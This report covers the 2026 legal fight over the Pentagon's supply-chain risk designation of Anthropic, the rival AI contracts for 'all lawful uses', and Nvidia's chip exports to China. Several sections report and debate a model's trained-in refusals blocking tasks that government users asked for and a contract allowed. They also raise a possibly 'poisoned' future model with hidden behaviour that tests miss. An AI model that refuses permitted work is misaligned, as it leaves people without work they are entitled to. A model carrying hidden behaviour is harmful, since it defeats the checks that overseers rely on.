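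On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered that case. It was unwilling to make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. The judges also said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The ruling left the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude blocked by a court under one law but in force under the other.

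At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Hegseth had spectacularly overreached.

#### The August ruling for Anthropic

Lin heard final arguments on 30 July, which Parloff reported live for Lawfare. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

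The government argued that this was a contract negotiation that involved no protected speech, and that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. Lin found several reasons to doubt the second claim. The restrictions had been in place for two years while the government praised Claude and gave Anthropic security clearances. No official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. Both posts attacked the company's ideology, and Michael's memorandum counted its conduct in the press against it. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, by that argument, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company.

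The technical part of Michael's case had largely failed by then. Anthropic's staff gave sworn evidence that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government produced nothing to contradict this and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned." That danger is real, since tests can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

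Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the government acted. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any, and the risk assessment had come from Michael instead of the intelligence official named in the Pentagon's own regulations. The government no longer defended the ban on commerce with Anthropic and conceded that no statute supported it.

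She treated the government's other dealings with Anthropic as further evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. In April the White House had discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news outlets had reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government pointed to Anthropic's rapid growth that spring, but Lin discounted this because the injunction was already protecting the company. Lin sided with the government in rejecting the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. Some or all of the claims against several agencies also failed, because those agencies had taken no part in the measures or had taken only interim steps.

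#### The September ruling for the Pentagon

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and more than once those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority thought the president and the Secretary of War should weigh such risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

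Lin had considered much the same history and found it harmless. Government lawyers repeatedly cited a refusal involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The only basis for the overseas dispute was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Anthropic took no step to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Lin looked for signs that Anthropic would commit sabotage and saw none. The appeals judges asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would follow instructions, which is much easier to show.

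The wording of the two laws explains part of this difference. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests has arguably manipulated the product to deny the customer a function, though it is hardly an adversary intent on subversion. If this training counts as manipulation, the company's motive hardly matters, and every major AI developer could qualify, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

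The law on notice also differs. Lin relied partly on an August decision in which the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. But Section 4713 expressly allows the government to give notice after an urgent exclusion. The September majority held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

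The courts are harder to reconcile on free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation. Lin found that the company's public criticism had been decisive. Both could be right if Hegseth had a legitimate reason to drop Anthropic as a supplier but an illegitimate one for trying to cut it off from the rest of the defence industry. But Lin also found that the section 3252 designation was retaliatory, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

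Henderson dissented. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), links her dissent to the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought did not cover Anthropic.

#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling.

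In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves other contractors less certain of where they stand.

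As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are not many, and appeals courts turn down most requests for the full court to take a case.

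### Why a developer might set limits

On surveillance, Anthropic argued in the negotiations that AI changes what the government can learn about Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address." US agencies can, for example, buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant. Until recently such records posed little threat to most people, because no agency had enough analysts to study everyone. A model can go through millions of them and work out who attends which church, clinic or political meeting. A contract for all lawful uses would allow this analysis. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying such records without a warrant, but it did not become law.

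A company's limit is a poor substitute for a law because it covers only that company's model, and the agency can turn to a competitor that has no such limit. The limit can still delay the practice and draw attention to it, which may give Congress time to act.

Anthropic relied more on knowledge of its own product when it argued for limits on autonomous weapons. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from second-guessing how the military runs its operations. Suppose a model misreads one field report in a thousand. That error rate is tolerable when an analyst checks the model's work, but in a weapon that fires without human approval, the same error could kill a family by targeting the wrong car. The developer has probably seen more of these failures than any customer.

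This is a good reason for a developer to warn its customers but a weaker reason to forbid the use, since the Pentagon tests models on its own scenarios and knows more about weapons than Anthropic does. The argument weakens as models become more reliable. It can also be used against the company, as when Katsas and Rao treated the unpredictability of AI as a reason to distrust its supplier.

The remaining argument is that a seller may generally choose what to sell and on what terms, however good the model is, and a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would erode "the very purpose for which our company was founded." The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued in a brief to Lin that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards themselves as design choices (FIRE, 2026). In the *Trade Associations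 Amicus Brief* (2026), technology trade groups objected to officials using national security findings as a pretext in disagreements over contract terms.

Anthropic had far more outside support than the Pentagon in the appeal. Former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google joined briefs on its side. The government had one supporting brief, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The briefs for Anthropic suggest that many people outside the company also fear arbitrary punishment, though some signers might have chosen different limits or none.

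### The objection that a company gains a veto

The institute's lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected, in a quote published by AFPI, to a company becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president who misuses the army.

Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. For example, a base might be attacked by more drones than its crew could track. If the commander wanted Claude to control the guns and the contract forbade it, someone would have to reach an Anthropic executive, possibly in the middle of the night. Even if the executive always agreed, the commander would have to wait for a private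 company's permission to defend the base.

Lin took a milder view of the same offer, since Anthropic was offering to relax a limit that the Pentagon could have rejected before signing. She found no evidence that the company had asked for a wider role in operations. Anthropic replies that it never tried to control individual operations. A buyer who is told of a limit in advance knows what it is buying, and the Pentagon had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out. "Veto" is the wrong word for this contract term because Anthropic could not enforce it. Once Claude was running on the Pentagon's machines, the company could not see or prevent a violation.

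That reply works less well for restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. If Claude refuses a task in the middle of an operation, the user can't overrule it by showing that the contract allows the task. Testing before use reduces this problem but can't cover everything a war might require. The reply also depends on the Pentagon being able to switch suppliers quickly, and a developer's terms become more like a veto as its model gets harder to replace.

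Vague terms make the problem worse because people disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and if the company alone decides, it gains some of the power that Thayer objects to. Real-time permission is the hardest part of Anthropic's position to defend. A developer could meet much of the objection by defining its limits narrowly, settling them before deployment, and leaving later disputes to a court or an agreed arbitrator. It could also promise to keep supplying the model while the customer switches to another, as Anthropic offered to do.

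### What a company may still insist on

Although the two courts reached different results, both accept that the Pentagon can stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. Neither ruled that a company has to sell its model for every lawful use. A developer may therefore keep its limits but has no right to the contract.

The harder question is how far the government can go beyond switching suppliers. Lin's ruling protects a company from a government-wide ban or a boycott imposed to punish its speech, but a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to treat a company's refusal to change its terms, together with restrictions built into its model, as a national security risk. If that ruling stands, other agency heads could use the same law in the same way, and companies that hope to sell to the government may hesitate to propose any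 limits. Being open about restrictions may not help much, since the D.C. Circuit counted them against Anthropic even though the company freely admits them.

Neither court decided whether the First Amendment protects a model's safeguards. Lin based her decision on retaliation for Anthropic's public statements and did not rule on the company's claim of viewpoint discrimination. A company that refused the same terms quietly would have a weaker case under her ruling, because it would have made no public criticism.

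The Defense Production Act also remains untested in this dispute, because Hegseth threatened to use it but did not. Ordering a company to retrain a model to remove a refusal would go further than ordering it to deliver an existing model ahead of other customers' orders. Retraining would be much closer to having its engineers build a new product, and Anthropic could argue that the government was forcing it to rewrite its own speech.

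## Leaving all lawful uses to the home government

xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. In 2026 each of them agreed to supply a model for the Pentagon's classified networks and to let the department use it for any lawful purpose. The reasoning behind this course is that a government answers to voters and courts for the way it uses force, while a software company answers to its owners. OpenAI and Google say they still have red lines against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so their agreements also test whether a company can give up the final say and keep some protection.

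### The case for state authority

Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, made a constitutional argument in February. Congress passes laws, agencies write regulations under them, and the military complies. He told reporters that it "is not democratic" for a company to add its own rules on top of these (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). He did not object to all guardrails, and in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* he asks for ones "tuned for our use cases," provided that those uses are lawful.

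Michael also made a practical complaint in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). When he took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found 25 pages of conditions, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He then spent three months in talks about exceptions, such as the one for drone attacks, but said he couldn't predict every exception a department of three million people might need.

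Anthropic disputes parts of this account, and by the end of February it had cut its conditions to two. That resolves the issue of the 25 pages, but not the problem of prediction. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive," and gave the example of defending an asset during an offensive action. He thought elected leaders should answer such questions.

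Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, gives three reasons for letting the state decide which uses to allow. First, key terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and deciding what they mean is a legal and political judgment that democracies give to legislatures, courts and military authorities. Second, limits differ between vendors, so an operation might comply with one provider's policy and break another's. Third, once a model becomes part of the infrastructure of war, the power to suspend it gives the provider leverage, even if it never uses that power.

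The point about leverage is the strongest. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael described the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic as a shocking discovery, and no commander wants to learn in the middle of an operation that a supplier has doubts. The point about vague terms is weaker, because "lawful" also needs interpreting. Vagueness is a good argument for letting a public body interpret the terms, but not for having no terms.

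Ben Thompson made a harsher argument in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If a private company had developed them and then tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. Current models are not that powerful, Thompson wrote, but Amodei expects them to become so. Thompson argued that the government will destroy a company on that path or remove its chief executive unless the company accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions to Congress and the president.

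Thompson did not want Anthropic destroyed, and he thought new laws should deal with AI surveillance. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) presents his argument as a description of how power works, not an endorsement of what the Pentagon did. The argument is also partly advice, since he concluded that Anthropic "needs to align itself with that reality."

### What the companies agreed

Less is known about xAI than about the other companies. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that a defence official confirmed the agreement on 23 February, before Anthropic's deadline had passed. Neither side has published the text. In March the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked the Pentagon for a copy, and in July Warren was still asking how xAI's terms differed from the other companies' terms. Nothing public shows whether xAI kept any safeguard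 of its own.

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy." OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes," consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control."

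On 2 March, after a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording on surveillance. It forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract. The model runs only in the cloud, never on a drone or other device in the field. OpenAI operates its own "safety stack" around the model, including classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI also says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

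Google's contract for classified work is not public, but The Information, a technology news outlet, reported some of its wording in April. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Google signed the same day that more than 600 employees urged its chief executive to refuse all classified work. The employees argued that Google could not know how the military used its models. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

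On the same day, Google disclosed that it had left a contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that records seen by Bloomberg point to an internal ethics review. A company that accepts every lawful use of a general model can still decline to build a particular weapon.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists xAI's parent SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Only OpenAI's terms and the reported parts of Google's are detailed enough to compare with what Anthropic sought.

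| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Not intended" for domestic mass surveillance |
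| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended" for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical safeguards | Refusals trained into the model; no view of how the Pentagon uses it | Cloud only; filters run by OpenAI; cleared staff | Filters that Google adjusts on request |
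| Who interprets the limits | Disputed: the Pentagon says Anthropic wanted to decide | Mainly the government | The government |

OpenAI's surveillance clause is broader than Anthropic's in one way, because it covers deliberate monitoring of any American, while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance. Google's clause is much weaker. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Information that words such as "is not intended for" indicate that a use is unwelcome but do not make it a breach of contract.

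Anthropic could neither monitor Claude on the Pentagon's systems nor shut it down. OpenAI says it can check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines and can update the filters that block requests. On paper, the Pentagon therefore accepted a supplier with more technical power to stop a use than Anthropic, which it had just excluded for fear of being cut off. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who defended Anthropic, adds that the government accepted termination conditions from OpenAI that it had supposedly found intolerable from Anthropic.

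This arrangement may not survive a serious disagreement. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, asks which term prevails if OpenAI's filters block a use that the contract allows. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," which suggests the department would want the contract to prevail. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that having the best models would persuade the government to put up with OpenAI's safety stack even if it "annoys them." That would require OpenAI to stay ahead of its competitors, and Altman expected at least one, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

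### How much "lawful" rules out

A promise to obey the law adds little where no law exists. Warren (2026) points out in her July letter to Hegseth that no US statute forbids lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander might satisfy it by approving each shot, or perhaps by switching on a system that chooses its own targets for an hour. The Pentagon decides which is appropriate, and it can rewrite the directive.

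OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to current laws and policies even if they change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reply that "lawful" normally means lawful at the time of use. Their best precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later withdrew those rules. The banks' contracts required them to obey all applicable statutes, and the Supreme Court read this to include later statutes.

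Their other main precedent, *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), helps them less. Congress had banned the free railway passes that the company had promised, so the company could not lawfully provide them. A looser weapons policy, however, would not stop the Pentagon from keeping a stricter promise. The difficulty for OpenAI is that the published text doesn't clearly contain such a promise. The clause cites the 2023 directive by date only in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

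The law covers surveillance more fully, but it has gaps, including the purchase of data without a warrant. OpenAI's amendment addresses that gap, though Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could leave the prohibition with little effect. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign company's contacts, and the answer includes profiles of 200 Americans who have met the company's staff. The analyst did not set out to monitor Americans, so the Pentagon could call the profiles incidental rather than intentional.

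Defenders of the agreements can fairly reply that the Constitution, the surveillance statutes and the law of war bind the government whatever a contract contains. Michael also told Pirate Wires that domestic surveillance is not the Pentagon's business. Defenders can add that a company that forbids a use Congress has left legal is filling a gap that elected lawmakers chose to leave, or at least have not closed. Limiting the government to lawful uses therefore rules out a good deal, but it still permits much of what Anthropic's two restrictions covered.

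Timing favours the government too. It decides what is lawful when it acts, and a contractor that disagrees usually gets a ruling months or years later, often one that awards only money. Ending the contract would come too late to prevent the use the contractor objected to. OpenAI's filters are therefore more useful than its contract clauses, because they can stop a request before anyone acts on it. Its cloud-only rule keeps the model out of a drone that has lost its radio link, but does less to rule out an automated defence system at a base with a reliable connection.

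### The limits of the nuclear comparison

A nuclear weapon has one purpose and, in the United States, one lawful customer. ChatGPT alone, by contrast, has hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of them civilians, and a Pentagon contract is a small part of a frontier developer's business. Destroying such a company would deprive banks and hospitals, as well as the army, of its models. AI's military value also comes from separate improvements, such as better analysis and faster planning, and several competitors can supply most of them, so no developer has a monopoly like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb in 1945.

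Thompson can answer some of this. Civilian revenue pays for better models, so a popular product might give a company independent power sooner than military contracts would. His argument also concerns what happens if models become as powerful as Amodei predicts, so their present uses cannot refute it.

Wiblin argues that the comparison does not explain what the government did, because officials who feared a private nuclear power would have worried about every frontier developer, guarded against leaks to China and asked Congress for legislation. Instead, in February they punished one company over its contract terms and signed with its competitors, which were building much the same technology. The government has since extended its oversight to other developers' releases. That fits Thompson's prediction better, but it came through executive action rather than legislation.

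Wiblin also objects that Thompson infers what people should accept from what powerful states can be expected to do. The nuclear precedent doesn't support that inference either. In 1946, Congress put atomic energy under the control of a civilian commission by statute. If AI is comparable, this precedent supports public control of the technology, but it doesn't show that the armed forces should be free to use it however the executive thinks lawful.

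### Congress and policy by contract

Michael's argument relies on Congress to set the rules, yet Congress has set few. "It's Congress that is absent," Gruber (2026) wrote in a reply to Thompson, noting that the administration had renamed the Department of Defense without the act of Congress required to make the change official. At the end of April, Congress was still far from passing safeguards for military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). One group was lobbying for a "five-second rule" that would give human operators at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposed action. Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the eight agreements except that they allowed lawful operational use on classified systems.

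Congress controls the military's budget and can forbid a use of AI if it can pass a law, so its silence may mean it is content to leave the matter to an elected president. That argument would be more convincing if legislators had seen the contracts. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support company restrictions on military use as to oppose them. This is evidence that many people want limits, though they might prefer Congress to set them.

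The contracts are also setting some of the rules that legislation would normally set. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, calls this "regulation by contract." Unlike a statute, which legislators debate in public and which binds every agency and supplier, a contract binds only the parties that signed it. They can also change it quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did over a weekend of criticism. Many of these deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Those rules normally provide a procedure for disputes, but without them the company has only the procedures it negotiated.

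The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that contracts are more promising, because a government can use them to turn its legal and policy aims into technical requirements before anyone deploys a system. That probably works for standards the state wants its suppliers to meet, such as a maximum error rate in identifying vehicles, but it works less well for limits on the state itself, because the state is the customer and can buy from another supplier.

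### Who is capturing whom

A common worry about military contractors is that they capture the state and bend public decisions to private interests. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace that danger to a long decline in the government's role in arms production. In the Second World War, government planners allocated scarce materials to arms makers and set prices and wages. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing more of its technology development to industry, and it lost much of its ability to build and maintain weapons. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, and the industry merged into a handful of dominant firms. The savings expected from competition mostly did not materialize.

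Under Project Maven, too, taxpayers funded the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to choose targets, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military.

The 2026 agreements also support the opposite worry, that the state is capturing the firms. Hegseth gave his department 180 days to put the "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, would go further and stop AI systems from refusing government requests because of a supplier's own policies. Google agreed to adjust its filters for one customer over the objections of hundreds of its staff. Warren cites a report that Pentagon officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give in as well. If every large developer accepts such terms, a company that wants limits will find it harder to hold out, and its engineers will have fewer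 places to go.

The argument against capture is that the companies signed the terms, which cover only what the government buys. A customer does not capture a seller by insisting on its own specifications. The argument for capture depends on what happens to companies that refuse, and Anthropic lost far more than a contract when it refused.

Both kinds of dependence can grow at once. The Pentagon now has more freedom under its contracts, but Toh and Mullins found in October that it was still unclear whether the department had adequately replaced Claude. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data military AI relies on, and to accept the extra cost. An "all lawful uses" clause lets officials use a model in a targeting system, but they still need their own staff who can tell when the model is wrong.

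## Selling to both the United States and China

Microsoft is one of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, but it once hoped to stay out of conflicts between governments. In February 2017 its president, Brad Smith, told a security conference in San Francisco that the technology industry should become a "trusted and neutral digital Switzerland," protecting customers everywhere and helping no government attack them. He also wanted governments to sign a "Digital Geneva Convention" to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime.

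In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention, but governments never signed one. In April 2018 Microsoft and 33 other companies promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses, but six months later Smith publicly defended selling technology to the US armed forces. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia and helped Ukraine defend its networks.

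Smith's idea suited security software, because a company can fix a flaw for every customer without arming any of them. AI chips are harder to sell neutrally, because the same chip can run a hospital's model one year and a military planner's the next. Unlike Switzerland, a company also has no border of its own to control.

Nvidia, another of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, has tried harder than any other AI company to keep selling to China as well. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, used Smith's word when she called the company "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud." (A neocloud is a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips.) She meant that Nvidia doesn't own a cloud that competes with its customers. Staying neutral between the United States and China is much harder, because the US government must license the export of an advanced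 chip and the Chinese government must let the customer buy it. Either government can stop the sale or charge for it.

### The argument over selling chips to a rival

The best argument for selling to China is that it keeps Chinese developers reliant on Nvidia's software. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia hardware. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou has spent five years tuning its training code for CUDA. Moving to Huawei's chips would mean rewriting much of that code and debugging it again, so the laboratory has little reason to switch while it can still buy from Nvidia. If the US government cuts off its supply, it has to switch. Huawei then gets the orders and a demanding customer whose complaints help it improve, which makes switching easier for the next customer.

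Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut US companies out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reported. In its August quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) told investors that this was already happening, and that its absence from China had helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers "to challenge us worldwide." Open-weight models could spread the effect, because developers in many countries run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. If the companies behind these models start to design them for Huawei's chips, some of those developers may buy Huawei's chips too.

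Supporters of sales also argue that the revenue pays for American research. This was a good argument in early 2025. In the quarter that ended that April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, its chip for the Chinese market, and spent about $4 billion on research and development. The argument is poor now because Nvidia can fund its research without those sales. In the quarter to July 2026, it had almost no revenue from China but spent $7.1 billion on research and $19.7 billion on buying back its own shares.

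The remaining claim is that Nvidia's sales slow its Chinese rivals by taking their customers. That works only if the Chinese government lets customers choose. It can instead allow in enough American chips for the few developers that need them most and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese manufacturers. China would then gain computing power without the dependence on American chips that was supposed to justify the sales.

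Opponents of chip sales to China begin their argument with the computing power the chips provide. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 H200s, which have about the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips equal to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total equal to roughly two million H100s. One quarter's licensed sales would therefore have added about 4 percent to that total.

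Selling chips to China can also leave fewer for American customers. Kress expects supply to limit Nvidia's growth until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year, so a chip made for China may use memory or factory capacity that could have been used to make one for an American buyer.

The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. China gets the computing power as soon as the chips arrive, while any dependence on CUDA builds up over years and may never give the United States much influence. But a complete ban would give Chinese companies the strongest reason to leave CUDA. How much that matters depends on how soon Huawei could supply the same computing power.

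### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the export limits the US government set in October 2023. Its processor is weak by Nvidia's standards but its memory is fast, which makes it better at running finished models than at training new ones. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export even this chip to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

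The government relented in July and promised licences. In August President Trump announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue in return. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so the arrangement had a weak legal basis. By the end of August the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect, according to Fortune, and Nvidia warned investors that the deal could lead to litigation.

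By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told CNBC that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia had made the same argument more politely. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark had offended Chinese leaders and strengthened their opposition to the H20.

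On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor," a hidden feature that would let outsiders track or disable it. Members of Congress had recently proposed making chipmakers add tracking features to catch smugglers. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors but acknowledged that the Chinese government's questions had discouraged customers.

The US government began granting H20 licences that August. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them, and 15 percent of that would have been $9 million.

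### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and that the US government would take 25 percent of the sales. The Commerce Department published the conditions on 13 January 2026. It had previously presumed it would refuse export licences for such chips, but would now judge each application separately.

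An exporter had to show that the chip was on sale in the United States, that American buyers had enough supply, and that production for China would not use factory capacity needed for American orders. The total processing power of a product shipped to China could not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ship up to 500,000 to Chinese ones. The Chinese buyer needed procedures to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.

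The testing also gave the government a way to collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States for inspection. The government charges a 25 percent tariff when they arrive, which is formally a tax on imports rather than exports.

Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers, which means the tariff comes out of its own profit. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and sells for $20,000. The gross profit is normally $15,000. If the tariff applies to the full price, the profit falls to $10,000, so the sale is still worth making.

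The Chinese government responded quickly. On 14 January Reuters reported that Chinese customs authorities had told customs agents the H200 was not permitted, and that officials had told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. Two weeks later Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies. The US government started granting licences for small amounts in February, but Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, for H200s it did not expect to sell. By late August it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. The deliveries made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to July.

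Nvidia's sales of licensed chips rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter, still only about 2 percent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. But on 17 November Kress, by then the interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. The halt raised doubts about a licensing arrangement that the two governments had negotiated, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

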